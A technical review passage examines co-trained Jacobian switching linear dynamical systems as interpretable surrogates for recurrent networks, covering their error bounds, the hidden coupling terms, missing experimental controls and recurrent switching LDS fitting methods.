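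Setting one of the task weights to zero changes the procedure's purpose. Setting $\lambda_{\text{RNN}} = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{JSLDS}} = 0$ aims to make the network more interpretable. The surrogate still has to approximate the network and expand around fixed points, but it no longer has to trade either off against its own task performance. Setting $\lambda_{\text{RNN}} = 0$ and $\lambda_{\text{JSLDS}} = 1$ produces a switching system that shares its parameters across regimes. The network then mainly serves to generate matrices, and if $R_a$ is also zero, it doesn't have to solve the task when run on its own. Smith and colleagues suggest both variants as possibilities. Their own flip-flop setting is a milder version of the first. It weights the network's task loss slightly more, which generally improved the performance of both systems.

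### The error of one step

Suppose that the surrogate starts from the network's true state $h$, and write $e^* = E(h)$. The surrogate replaces $F(e^*,u^*)$ in the Taylor expansion with $e^*$ and drops the second-order remainder $\rho$, so its error is

$$F(h,u) - G(h,u) = \underbrace{F(e^*,u^*) - e^*}_{\text{residual}} + \rho$$

With changes in the input included, the bound on the remainder becomes

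$$\lVert\rho\rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2}M\left(\lVert h-e^*\rVert^2 + \lVert u-u^*\rVert^2\right)$$

where $M$ now covers the second derivatives in the state and input together. $R_e$ controls the residual and has no direct influence on the remainder, which is small only if the state is close to the expansion point, the input is close to $u^*$, or the network has little curvature there. Pressure on the remainder comes from $R_a$ and the surrogate's task loss.

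A small residual doesn't always mean that a true fixed point is close by. Writing $r$ for the residual and applying the linearization again, the distance to the nearby fixed point $h^*$ satisfies

$$(I - J)(h^* - e^*) \approx r$$

In a mode with eigenvalue 0.99, a residual of 0.001 at $e^*$ puts the network's fixed point 0.1 away. If the network starts at $e^*$ with no input, it drifts about 0.022 towards that point in 25 steps, while the surrogate stays at $e^*$ because $e^*$ is a fixed point of the surrogate. An error of that size may not matter in a short trial, but it could in a longer one.

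The input part of the bound differs greatly between the two test tasks. In the flip-flop task, each of the three channels carries a pulse with probability two thirds, so $\lVert u-u^*\rVert^2$ averages 2. In the integration task, two noisy streams with a standard deviation of 0.125 give an average of about 0.03. The networks have different curvature, so their bounds are not directly comparable, but the flip-flop inputs are a much harder test of the linearization.

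Restricting the expansion points to fixed and slow points can also reduce accuracy. *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems* (Geadah, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar error bound for a model whose matrices depend on an observed external variable, such as a mouse's head direction. For each value of that variable, the bound is lowest when the expansion point is the average of the states that occur at that value. This average is usually not a fixed point, so the approximation keeps the constant term that the JSLDS drops. The JSLDS has to expand around a fixed or slow point even when all the states approximated around that point lie to one side of it. The advantage is that its eigenvalues describe motion around a resting state of the network.

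### In what sense the surrogate is linear

Collecting the terms in $a_{t-1}$ gives

$$a_t = J\,a_{t-1} + (I-J)\,e^*_t + B\,(u_t - u^*)$$

With $e^*_t$ held constant, this is an ordinary linear system. But $e^*_t$ depends on $a_{t-1}$ through a nonlinear network, and $J$ and $B$ depend on $e^*_t$. A small change in the state therefore changes the displacement that $J$ multiplies and can also move the expansion point.

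Smith and colleagues do not calculate the second effect, but it follows from their equations by the chain rule. Let $E'$ be the Jacobian of the expansion network. Then

$$\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_{t-1}} = J + (I - J)\,E' + C$$

where $C$ collects the terms that come from changes in $J$ and $B$ as the expansion point moves. Those terms are proportional to $a_{t-1} - e^*_t$ or to $u_t - u^*$, so they are small when the state is near its expansion point and the input is near $u^*$. An analyst who reads the eigenvalues of $J$ as the surrogate's local behaviour is assuming that both extra terms are negligible.

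The first of them has a simple connection with the residual. Write $r(a) = F(E(a), u^*) - E(a)$ for the residual as a function of the surrogate's state. Differentiating it gives $r'(a) = (J - I)E'$, and so

$$(I-J)\,E' = -r'(a)$$

If every state in some neighbourhood has an exact fixed point as its expansion point, the residual is zero throughout that neighbourhood and this term vanishes. That can happen in two ways. If the fixed points are isolated and $J$ has no eigenvalue of 1, the matrix $I - J$ is invertible, so $E'$ must be zero. $E$ is then locally constant, so $C$ also vanishes and the surrogate is exactly linear there. On a line attractor, $e^*$ may move as the state changes, but only along the line. $J$ leaves displacements in that direction unchanged, so $I - J$ maps them to zero. $C$ can still be nonzero there if $J$ or $B$ varies along the line.

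The derivation also shows where the surrogate cannot be locally linear. $E$ is built from tanh units, so it is continuous and must return some points that are not fixed as it passes from one isolated fixed point to another. In the one-unit network, a good expansion network would return 0 for states near 0, and 0.9575 for states near 0.9575. Just above 0, $E(a)$ is then smaller than $a$, and just below 0.9575 it is larger, so $E(a) = a$ at some state in between. The displacement from the expansion point is zero at that state, so the surrogate has a fixed point there that the network lacks.

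Suppose this happens at 0.479, where $E$ rises with a slope of 10. The network would move from there to 0.743. The Jacobian at the expansion point is 0.895, which suggests that small displacements shrink. But the surrogate's true derivative is $0.895 + 0.105 \times 10$, or about 1.94, so small displacements nearly double. Training may not remove this point, because $R_e$ counts only the states that the surrogate visits. For example, a trajectory that goes from 0.4 to 0.8 in one step never passes through 0.479.

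Control engineers have met the same algebra. Wang, Tóth and Manchester (2019), in *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics*, describe a gain-scheduled controller that applies the rule

$$u = u_e(\sigma) + K(\sigma)\,[x - x_e(\sigma)]$$

where $x_e$ and $u_e$ are the state and control at an equilibrium, $K$ is the gain designed for it, and $\sigma$ indicates which equilibrium is relevant. Designers treat $\sigma$ as an independent quantity, but the finished controller computes it from $x$. Differentiating the finished rule gives $K$ plus a "hidden coupling term", $(u_e' - K x_e')\,\sigma'$, where the primes denote derivatives. If $E$ takes the place of both equilibrium functions and $J$ that of $K$, this becomes $(I-J)E'$. Wang and colleagues warn that hidden coupling terms can make the closed loop unstable even when the design calculations guaranteed stability.

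The same caution applies to the rollout bound for $a_t$, whose expansion rate depends on the full derivative of the surrogate. Small eigenvalues of $J$ at every expansion point therefore do not guarantee that errors shrink during a trial.

Leith and Leithead's *Counter-Example to a Common LPV Gain-Scheduling Design Approach* shows how a common design method can fail. The method takes a nonlinear system's slopes at its equilibria and uses them as coefficients in one state-dependent model. In the example, the system includes the term $-|x|x$, which has a slope of $-2|x|$, so the model contains $-2|x|x$, twice the original term. A controller designed for the model settled within the required two seconds in simulation, but the nonlinear system appeared to be unstable under the same controller. The JSLDS avoids this mistake because it applies $J$ only to the displacement from $e^*$ and then adds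 $e^*$ back. Leith and Leithead also object to calling a system "linear parameter-varying" when its parameter depends on its own state, and prefer "quasi-LPV". The same objection applies to calling the JSLDS "switching linear".

Geadah and colleagues' model has no such coupling. Its matrices depend only on the outside variable, so for any given value of that variable the model is exactly linear in the state, and its Jacobian is the matrix the analyst sees. However, using the model requires measuring a suitable variable. Geadah and colleagues expect the model to perform poorly in tasks with long periods of internal deliberation, where outside measurements give little information about the state.

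A similar gap exists in language models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, freezes the nonlinear factors of a model at their values for one input text. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, but only for that text, because the factors depend on the input. For example, one of the functions involved is $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = 1$, the frozen factor is 0.731, but the true slope is 0.928 because changing $x$ also changes the factor.

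An analyst can easily measure the gap in a trained JSLDS by computing the surrogate's full derivative with automatic differentiation and comparing it with $J$ along real trajectories. The eigenvalues of $J$ describe the surrogate's local dynamics where the two agree. If they differ at some state, the surrogate is changing regime there, and the analysis must also describe $E$.

### Limits of the method

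Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the JSLDS is hard to make stochastic. An ordinary SLDS adds Gaussian noise with its own covariance in each regime. If the regimes are known, the state's distribution stays Gaussian and a Kalman filter can compute it exactly. In the JSLDS, noise in the state would pass through the expansion network and change the matrices, so the distribution would not stay Gaussian. The JSLDS therefore predicts a single trajectory without estimating its uncertainty. This limitation matters little for a trained network whose hidden states are all visible, but much more for noisy recordings from a brain.

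Smith and colleagues also had reservations about the expansion network, which in some experiments returned clusters of slightly different points where one would have been enough. The points in a cluster had nearly identical eigenvalues and eigenvectors, so each cluster defined essentially one linear system. They suggest that an additional penalty or an architecture tailored to the task might reduce the variation.

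The rearranged update offers a likely reason for the clusters. The expansion point enters it directly only through $(I-J)e^*$. In a mode with eigenvalue 0.98, moving $e^*$ by 0.1 changes both the prediction and the residual by only 0.002 if $J$ and $B$ stay the same, so the loss has almost no gradient pulling the points together. The clusters do little harm to predictions, but they complicate the claim that the method finds the number of regimes automatically, because an analyst still has to decide which expansion points count as the same one.

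If the expansion network $E$ also received its previous expansion point, the surrogate could retain information about its previous regime, much as an ordinary SLDS does, but $a_t$ would no longer be its complete state. If $E$ received the current input, a pulse could change the regime on the step when it arrives, and the response to that pulse would then no longer be linear, even from a known state.

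## What co-training achieved, and how it changed the network

Smith and colleagues tried the JSLDS on three-bit flip-flop memory, context-dependent integration and recordings from a monkey's motor system. On the two synthetic tasks they compared it with nearest-point linearization of a network trained in the usual way. Their measure was the relative error at each step,

$$\frac{\lVert h_t - \hat h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

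where $h_t$ is the network's hidden state and $\hat h_t$ is the surrogate's prediction of it. They averaged this error over every step of a batch of held-out trials, and trained ten networks for each method from different random weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the ten.

| Task | Network | Nearest-point linearization | JSLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit flip-flop | GRU, 100 units | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
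| Context-dependent integration | Vanilla RNN, 128 units | 0.3854 ± 0.0378 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

The JSLDS error is 8 times smaller on the first task and 42 times smaller on the second. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between random starts.

### Three-bit memory

An error of 0.036 is impressive on this task because the state changes so often. At each of the 25 steps, each channel has a one-in-three chance of receiving a pulse that flips its bit, so at least one bit flips on 70% of steps. If the hidden states sat at the corners of a cube centred on the origin, predicting no change would give a relative error of about 0.95. Real hidden states are arranged less regularly, but a surrogate could not reach 0.036 without predicting the flips correctly.

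To check that the expansion network had found real fixed points, Smith and colleagues ran the ordinary numerical search on the co-trained GRU. The slowest points it found clustered around the same eight places as the expansion points, one for each combination of the three stored bits.

The linear systems at these eight points show how the network ignores redundant pulses. There are six possible pulses, +1 or −1 on each of the three channels. At each point, Smith and colleagues took the dot products of the effects of these pulses with the top nine left eigenvectors of the Jacobian. The dot products were essentially zero except for the three pulses that would flip a bit. For example, when the network stores (−1, +1, −1), only +1 on the first channel, −1 on the second and +1 on the third have an effect.

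The task also requires the output to change on the step when the pulse arrives, so the pulse's immediate effect must move the output from one value to the other. The dot products with the output weights confirmed that each flipping pulse did this for its own channel and did not change the other two outputs.

### Context-dependent integration

The co-trained vanilla network integrated the relevant stream with a single linear mode of eigenvalue 1, while its other modes decayed quickly. Smith and colleagues then repeated Mante, Sussillo and colleagues' analysis of this task, projecting the JSLDS states onto a choice axis and two input axes, one for motion and one for colour. Stronger evidence in the relevant stream moved the state further along the choice axis, and the strength of the irrelevant stream did not affect the choice. The selection vectors also had the expected directions. The surrogate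 therefore recovered the known solution, with its two line attractors, without a separate search for fixed points.

The baseline's poor result on this task is puzzling, because the inputs are much smaller than in the flip-flop task and slow points usually cover the region that the trajectories cross. Yet the one-step error was 0.385, compared with about 0.10 for the LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews and scored by the same measure. Small states could have inflated the relative error, since an error of 0.05 is 5% of a state with norm 1 but 50% of a state with norm 0.1. The search may also have missed slow points, or the errors may come mostly from the first few steps, before the state reaches the line attractor. The error at each of the 25 steps would help to separate these explanations, but Smith and colleagues give only the average. Some of the 42-fold gap may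 therefore reflect a weak baseline.

### Recordings from a monkey

For the third experiment, Smith and colleagues put the JSLDS inside LFADS, a neural network that infers the dynamics of a brain area from the spikes of many neurons. Its encoder reads the spikes of one trial and infers a starting state. Its generator, an RNN, runs forward from that state and produces firing rates. The generator is hard to interpret, which critics of LFADS have complained about. Smith and colleagues replaced it with a 100-unit GRU and a JSLDS, trained together. The data came from 202 neurons over 2,296 trials, in which a monkey made reaches in a maze task with 108 conditions. Each trial lasted 900 milliseconds, or 180 steps of 5 milliseconds.

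The expansion points varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial. The surrogate had collapsed to a single linear system. With one expansion point $e^*$ and no input during the trial, its state after $t$ steps is

$$a_t = e^* + J^t\,(a_0 - e^*)$$

In this model, the same matrix governs every movement, so all the differences between the 108 kinds of reach come from the starting state $a_0$.

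Smith and colleagues checked the result against jPCA, an established method for finding planes in which neural activity rotates. Four of the linear system's top five planes of rotation were similar to the first four jPCA planes, if angles of 30 to 40 degrees count as similar, and the frequencies agreed closely. Two random planes in 100 dimensions are typically about 80 degrees apart, so the match is probably better than chance. However, the activity may fill far fewer than 100 dimensions, which would make close matches more likely by chance.

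Agreement with jPCA doesn't show that the generator is linear, because jPCA also fits a linear system. The JSLDS's closeness to the co-trained GRU is better evidence, but for this experiment Smith and colleagues show sample trials and give no average error.

They also trained LFADS without the JSLDS, found one fixed point in its generator, and concluded that this version had learned a single linear system too. One fixed point is not enough for that conclusion. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, found a single fixed point for each input frequency in networks that generate sine waves. The oscillation around that point was mildly unstable and would grow forever in a linear system, so the network's nonlinear terms must keep its amplitude steady. Testing whether the standard LFADS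 generator is linear over the range it uses would require a rollout of the linearization.

The L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, may also have contributed, because small weights keep a GRU's units in the range where they are nearly linear. The penalty was 0.02 for both versions of LFADS, 0.00001 for the integration networks, and zero for the flip-flop networks.

### What the error figures compare

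Smith and colleagues scored the JSLDS on rollouts, but they scored the standard method, the nearest-point surrogate, on one-step predictions because its rollouts diverged. This favoured the standard method, so the figures would understate the advantage of the JSLDS if the two tests differed in no other way.

But the two methods also had different networks to approximate. The nearest-point surrogate had to predict a network trained on the task alone, and the JSLDS had to predict one that training had adapted to it. The gain therefore mixes two effects: a better surrogate and a network that is easier to linearize. Most of the combinations that would separate them have no published figure:

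| Surrogate and scoring | Standard network | Co-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest point, one step | 0.290 (flip-flop), 0.385 (integration) | no figure |
| Nearest point, rollout | diverged | no figure |
| JSLDS, one step | no figure | no figure |
| JSLDS, rollout | no figure | 0.036 (flip-flop), 0.009 (integration) |

One missing control is to train a GRU on the task, freeze its weights $\theta$, and then train only the JSLDS's expansion network. A rollout error near 0.036 would mean that the JSLDS can approximate the GRU accurately without changing it, whereas an error near 0.29 would mean that the GRU has to adapt to the JSLDS.

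The other missing control is nearest-point linearization of the co-trained network. This would have taken very little extra work on the flip-flop task, since Smith and colleagues had already found that network's fixed points numerically. If this simpler method also did well there, the expansion network would add little beyond convenience.

A further check would find the lowest one-step prediction error that any switching rule could achieve on the standard network using the same list of fixed and slow points. At each step, the experimenter would try the linearization around every point on the list and keep the one with the smallest error. If the error stayed at 0.2, the cause would be the available linearizations, not the choice among them.

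### From stable corners to marginal ones

Co-training changed the fixed points of the flip-flop network, which Smith and colleagues compared with those of a standard GRU trained on the same task. The standard GRU had the classic solution, with stable fixed points at the corners of a cube and saddles between them. The co-trained GRU instead had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When Smith and colleagues loosened the tolerance of the numerical search, they found more marginally stable points between the corners, where the standard GRU had saddles.

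The result held across random initializations. Smith and colleagues also started co-training from the weights of a standard GRU already trained on the task. Co-training shifted the network from its classic solution to the marginal one and reduced the linearization error as much as before.

This differs greatly from what ordinary training produces. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on three-bit memory, covering four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 random seeds. Their representative network has eight stable points and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. To compare the networks, they drew a graph for each, with the fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as edges. The graphs were very similar across architectures, and more than 90% of the networks had the same number of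 fixed points.

Smith and colleagues suggest, without saying why, that co-training makes the stable corners less stable and the unstable saddles more stable, so that both end up close to marginally stable. The fixed-point penalty $R_e$ may explain it. The expansion network is continuous, so during training it is likely to return points that lie between two corners. In the classic solution, the penalty is high at most such points because the network flows away from them. If the network hardly moves anywhere along the edge between two corners, the penalty almost vanishes there. Repeating the experiment with a smaller weight on $R_e$ would test this.

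The one-unit memory $x_t = \tanh(2x_{t-1})$ shows how a change of this kind can reduce the error without improving the surrogate. If the weight is lowered from 2 to 1.05, the network still has three fixed points and stores one bit. The slope at 0 falls from 2 to 1.05, while the slope at the two stored values, which are now ±0.371, rises from 0.166 to 0.906. Between the stored values, the largest one-step error of the nearest-point rule drops from 0.214 to 0.011. The states are also smaller, but even as a fraction of the next state, the worst error is about five times lower.

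A smaller weight also weakens the memory, because small displacements from the stored value shrink more slowly. With a weight of 2, only 3% of a displacement is left after two steps, while with a weight of 1.05, 37% is left after ten. The co-trained GRU's memory is probably weaker in a similar way. In a mode whose eigenvalue has a modulus between 0.975 and 1.025, a displacement ends a 25-step trial at between 53% and 185% of its original size.

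This weakness hardly hurts performance on Smith and colleagues' version of the task, because a bit lasts only three steps on average before a pulse flips it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used 100-step trials with a flip probability of 5% per step, so a bit had to last 20 steps or more on average. Over 100 steps, a mode with eigenvalue 1.025 would enlarge an error twelvefold. Co-training on that version might well keep the stable corners, or the linearization error might have to be larger.

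On the other two tasks, co-training hardly changed the fixed points. Smith and colleagues trained a vanilla network on integration without the JSLDS and found essentially the same line attractors, again with a top eigenvalue of 1. The other eigenvalues tended to have larger imaginary parts, so those modes oscillated more as they decayed. LFADS had a single fixed point with or without co-training. The extra loss terms probably had little effect because these solutions already suited a linear description.

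The integration error fell 42-fold although the line attractors stayed, so either the surrogate is much better or the network changed in a way that a plot of its fixed points doesn't show. For instance, the network could have used smaller hidden-state values and larger output weights. Smaller values would lower the agreement penalty $R_a$, which measures absolute differences, and would also make the units more linear. The tangent at zero overestimates $\tanh(0.5)$ by 8.2% but $\tanh(0.1)$ by only 0.33%. Comparing the typical size of the hidden states in the two networks would show whether this happened.

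The integration result may also depend on the architecture. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that vanilla networks integrate with one mode, while gated networks such as GRUs have many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread integration over several modes. Co-training might therefore rearrange more modes in a GRU that performs this task, but Smith and colleagues tried only the vanilla network.

### A more readable network or a different one

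Smith and colleagues treat the change as regularization, in which the added loss terms steer training towards solutions that linear systems describe well. They suggest that such networks might be more robust and generalize better, but say that larger studies are needed to test this.

This is a good argument if the goal is to find any network that performs a task. Ordinary training also reflects arbitrary choices, such as the strength of the weight penalty, and a preference for readable solutions is no stranger than a preference for small weights. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) also shapes attractors deliberately, using a penalty called temporal consistency regularization that encourages fixed-point attractors and shortens the early search phase of training. The JSLDS's explanation of the co-trained GRU is also well supported, since the numerical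 search found the same eight points.

Co-training makes the network more readable, but its drawbacks are unclear. Smith and colleagues show that the co-trained networks solve the tasks, but they don't compare their accuracy with that of standard networks. They also don't disturb the hidden states to see which kind of network recovers better. The eigenvalues near 1 suggest that the standard network would recover better on flip-flop memory.

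The argument fails when the question is about a network that already exists. Suppose that, as in the restart experiment, an analyst takes a trained GRU and continues training it with a JSLDS, then reports that it stores bits at marginally stable points with no saddles between them. The report would be wrong about the original network, which the analyst wanted to explain, even though it correctly described the retrained one.

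Neuroscientists who use trained networks as hypotheses about the brain have a related problem. They justify this use partly by claiming that the task determines the arrangement of fixed points, and *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* repeats the claim. But the co-trained GRUs learned the same task and reached a different solution, so the claim holds at most for a given kind of training loss. An experimenter could test which solution a brain uses, because a brain that stores memories at stable corners should recover from a small disturbance, while one that uses marginal points should not.

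Co-training did not change the fixed points on two of the three tasks, but an analyst cannot tell beforehand whether it will change them on a given task. Finding out requires a fixed-point search on the original network, and Smith and colleagues list avoiding that search as one of the method's advantages.

They also propose using the JSLDS to explore the limits of fixed-point analysis, because they expect the approximation to fail only where switching between linearizations describes the dynamics badly. The flip-flop result weakens this proposal, because the approximation succeeded on a network that had moved to a different solution. That success is little evidence of whether fixed points describe the standard GRU. Repeating the experiment with frozen weights would be a proper test.

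### Later work

Few researchers seem to have used the JSLDS since 2021, and no published test appears to include either of the missing controls. Tamura and Tanaka cite it in October 2026, but only in a list of fixed-point methods. Most work on related problems has taken other approaches.

*Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (2024) presents the closest idea. Its switching model also uses Taylor expansions around a set of reference points, but it learns the linear systems from data, and the reference points need not be fixed points. According to the paper, the model could fit the data almost perfectly if it had about as many reference points as time steps. The JSLDS uses $R_e$ to guard against such an uninformative fit, but $R_e$ also constrains the network.

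*Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* keeps the LFADS GRU and instead restricts an input that is constant within each trial but varies between trials. *Convergent neural dynamical systems for task control* fits linear models to the hidden activity of trained networks, partly because fixed points are hard to find in networks that receive continual input.

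*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the trained network unchanged, but uses a nonlinear surrogate. The network has 100 units and reports the sign of one of two inputs, depending on the context. Nearby trajectories settle onto a curve in state space, and a fifth-order polynomial in one variable describes the motion along it. Once the fast transients had died away, the mean trajectory error was about 0.03. The task and error measure differ from those used for JSLDS, so the errors can't be compared, but the result shows that a surrogate can approximate a network of this size without changing it.

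Marraffa and colleagues object that linear surrogates, including switching ones, cannot capture coexisting attractors. This is true of a single linear system but not of a switching one. Even the nearest-point surrogate of $\tanh(2x)$ has two attractors.

Their results raise a better objection, about the reference input. Their network has a stable fixed point near its starting states when there is no evidence. Under constant evidence, it has two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. Changing the evidence moves the unstable point along the curve, and the position of that point determines which starting states lead to which choice. The JSLDS computes its expansion points with the evidence set to zero, so they cannot show this rearrangement. That may matter little for Smith and colleagues' task, where the evidence is weak and noisy, but it would matter in a network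 that receives strong, steady input.

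## Switching models fitted to recorded trajectories

An analyst can also fit a switching model to hidden states recorded from a trained network. This leaves the network unchanged and requires neither its weights nor its update equation, so the same method works on recordings from a brain. But the data cover only the states that the trajectories visited.

*Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) presented the rSLDS, the switching model usually fitted to recorded trajectories. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the theoretical foundation for models in which a discrete state controls how brain areas communicate.

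### The model and its boundaries

The rSLDS describes a recording with a discrete state $z_t$ and a continuous state $x_t$, which usually has far fewer entries than the recording. When the recording consists of a network's hidden states $h_t$, the model is

$$x_{t+1} = A_{z_{t+1}} x_t + b_{z_{t+1}} + \text{noise}, \qquad h_t = C x_t + d + \text{noise}$$

Each of the $K$ regimes has its own matrix $A_k$, vector $b_k$ and noise covariance $Q_k$. A further term $V_k u_t$ can represent the network's inputs.

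In an ordinary SLDS, the next regime depends only on the current one, so the time spent in a regime follows a geometric distribution wherever the continuous state is. If a regime lasts 20 steps on average, 5% of visits last a single step and 13% last more than 40. The rSLDS makes the switch depend on $x_t$ through a rule called stick-breaking. It computes $K-1$ numbers, $\nu = R x_t + r$, and divides a total probability of 1 among the regimes in order:

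$$P(z_{t+1} = k) = \sigma(\nu_k) \prod_{j<k} \big(1 - \sigma(\nu_j)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Regime 1 has probability $\sigma(\nu_1)$, regime 2 has a fraction $\sigma(\nu_2)$ of the remaining probability, and so on, with the last regime receiving whatever is left. The hyperplane (flat surface) $\nu_j = 0$ divides the space left by the earlier regimes between regime $j$ and the later ones. Larger weights in $R$ make the boundaries sharper.

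For the one-unit network $x_t = \tanh(2x_{t-1})$, setting $\nu_1 = -100(x + 0.479)$ and $\nu_2 = -100(x - 0.479)$ assigns the states on the left to regime 1, those in the middle to regime 2 and those on the right to regime 3. At a distance of 0.05 from a boundary, the expected regime has a probability above 99%. The middle could not be regime 1, because a single cut separates regime 1 from the others, and the middle has a boundary on each side. The order of the regimes therefore limits which partitions the model can represent.

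In this example, $R$ and $r$ are the same in every regime. In Linderman and colleagues' general model, $R$ and $r$ depend on the current regime, so the boundary for leaving a regime can differ from the boundary for entering it. They found the simpler version easier to interpret and good enough for many systems.

### Fitting the model

Fitting the rSLDS means estimating its parameters and the two hidden sequences, $x$ and $z$. Gibbs sampling does this by drawing each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of the others.

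In an ordinary SLDS, every factor that involves $x_t$ is Gaussian once the regimes are known. An algorithm can therefore pass a message from each step to the next, as a Kalman filter does, containing the mean and covariance of the state given the data so far. Sampling backwards from the last step then gives a complete trajectory, in time proportional to its length.

State-dependent switching breaks this procedure, because the choice of regime at step $t+1$ is now evidence about the position of $x_t$. With two regimes, this evidence adds the factor

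$$\frac{e^{a\nu}}{1+e^{\nu}}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the model chose regime 1 and 0 otherwise. The product of this factor and a Gaussian isn't Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance no longer describe the message fully, and the integral for the next message has no closed form.

Linderman and colleagues solve this with an identity from Polson, Scott and Windle:

$$\frac{e^{a\nu}}{1+e^{\nu}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{(a-\frac{1}{2})\nu} \int_0^\infty e^{-\omega\nu^2/2}\, p(\omega)\, d\omega$$

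The density $p(\omega)$ is a Pólya-gamma distribution, which does not depend on $\nu$. The sampler treats $\omega$ as one more unknown and draws a value for it at every step. For a fixed $\omega$, the exponent is quadratic in $\nu$, so the factor is a Gaussian with mean $(a-\frac{1}{2})/\omega$ and variance $1/\omega$, and each switch acts as a noisy measurement of $\nu$. Since $\nu$ is linear in $x_t$, the factor is also Gaussian in $x_t$, and message passing can be used again. Adding $\omega$ introduces no approximation, because averaging over it restores the original model exactly.

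This machinery is often unnecessary for a trained network, because the analyst can use the recorded hidden states, or a fixed projection of them, as $x_t$. Linderman and colleagues call this special case a recurrent autoregressive hidden Markov model. The analyst can fit it by repeatedly estimating the regime at each time, running a linear regression within each regime, and fitting logistic regressions for the boundaries.

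Either version needs a good starting point. Linderman and colleagues first estimate $x$ with principal component analysis (PCA) or factor analysis. They then fit a model without state-dependent switching to get initial regimes and matrices. Finally, to order the regimes, they fit a logistic regression for each regime that separates it from the others, put the best-separated regime first, remove its time points and repeat.

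Fitting can still end in a poor solution. Zhang and Saxena, in *Inference of Neural Dynamics Using Switching Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that variational methods, which are faster than sampling, may get stuck using a single regime. Wu, Asamoah and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the suitability of piecewise-linear dynamical system models for cognitive neural dynamics*, found that the estimated regimes could settle after one or two iterations and trap the continuous state in the wrong region. They slowed the updates to prevent this, trained 40 copies of each model and kept the one that predicted validation data best.

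### Oval tracks and the Lorenz attractor

Linderman and colleagues first tested the rSLDS on data from a known switching system. The system's two-dimensional state moved around an oval track under four linear regimes, and the data were 10,000 steps of noisy ten-dimensional observations. Both the ordinary SLDS and the rSLDS could identify the regimes in the data, but only the rSLDS produced regular laps when simulated without data. The SLDS switched at random times, so its trajectories left the track.

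The second test used the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system of three nonlinear equations whose trajectories circle in one plane and occasionally jump to another. The models received only 100 binary observations per step, with a block of 200 steps missing. The rSLDS assigned one rotating linear system to each plane, placed a flat boundary between them and inferred the switches in the missing block. Its trajectories were noisy but resembled the attractor, whereas the SLDS kept switching regardless of position and its trajectories strayed far from the origin.

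These comparisons are visual, but Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured the same difference in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*. They trained switching models with nonlinear regimes on videos of a ball bouncing in a box, with one regime for each of four directions. On observed frames, the F1 score for the inferred regimes, where 1 is perfect, was 1.000 with state-dependent switching and 0.867 without it. On the 36 steps after the observations ended, the scores were 0.932 and 0.362, respectively. State-dependent switching therefore matters most for rollouts, and a surrogate for a recurrent network needs accurate rollouts.

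### From hidden states to a fitted model

To apply the method to a trained network, the analyst runs the network on many trials, records the hidden states, reduces their dimension, chooses $K$ and fits the model. Without inputs, $A_k$ and $b_k$ for a 128-unit network would contain 16,512 parameters per regime. Reducing the hidden states to ten principal components lowers this to 110.

Reducing the hidden states with PCA can discard directions that have little variance but still affect the next state. Two hidden states with the same ten components may then have different successors, and the fitted model can only treat the difference as noise. The linear map from $x_t$ to $h_t$ also confines the model's predictions to a flat subspace. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes low-dimensional models, including rSLDS, for this reason,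 since brain recordings appear to fill curved, higher-dimensional surfaces. Saturating tanh units can bend a network's hidden states in a similar way, so the model may need more components than the task requires.

Once the fit is done, each regime's fixed point follows from its matrices:

$$x^*_k = (I - A_k)^{-1}(b_k + V_k u^*)$$

Without inputs, this reduces to $(I-A_k)^{-1}b_k$. It is a fixed point of the whole model only if it lies where the switching rule selects regime $k$. Otherwise, the state moves towards this point but switches to another regime before reaching it.

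The input term allows fixed points to disappear. In a two-bit flip-flop network, Dinc and colleagues found that a steady input to one channel removed two of the four attractors. An rSLDS can reproduce this if the input moves $x^*_k$ out of its own region, but the fit is reliable only if the data include such inputs. The JSLDS's expansion points can show the disappearance only if the reference input includes the steady input, just as the reference input in Smith and colleagues' integration task included the context signal.

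In a regime with an eigenvalue near 1, a small error in $b_k$ moves the fixed point a long way, just as a small residual does in the JSLDS. The fixed point of a slow regime is therefore a rough guide to where the slow region lies.

When $x_t$ is visible, the regressions minimize one-step errors, whereas the JSLDS's agreement penalty compares whole rollouts. The regressions do not penalize errors that accumulate over a trial, so an analyst who fits an rSLDS should check it on rollouts from held-out trials.

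### Average slopes and Jacobians

The fitted $A_k$ looks like a Jacobian but measures something else. In one dimension, the regression slope in a regime is the covariance of $x$ and $F(x)$ divided by the variance of $x$. Integration by parts turns this into an average of the network's true slope:

$$a_k = \int F'(s)\, w(s)\, ds, \qquad w(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)\,\mathbf{1}(x>s)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}$$

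where $\mu$ is the mean state in the regime and $\mathbf{1}(x>s)$ is 1 when $x$ exceeds $s$ and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ are never negative and integrate to 1. If the states are spread evenly over an interval, the weights form a parabola with its peak at the centre.

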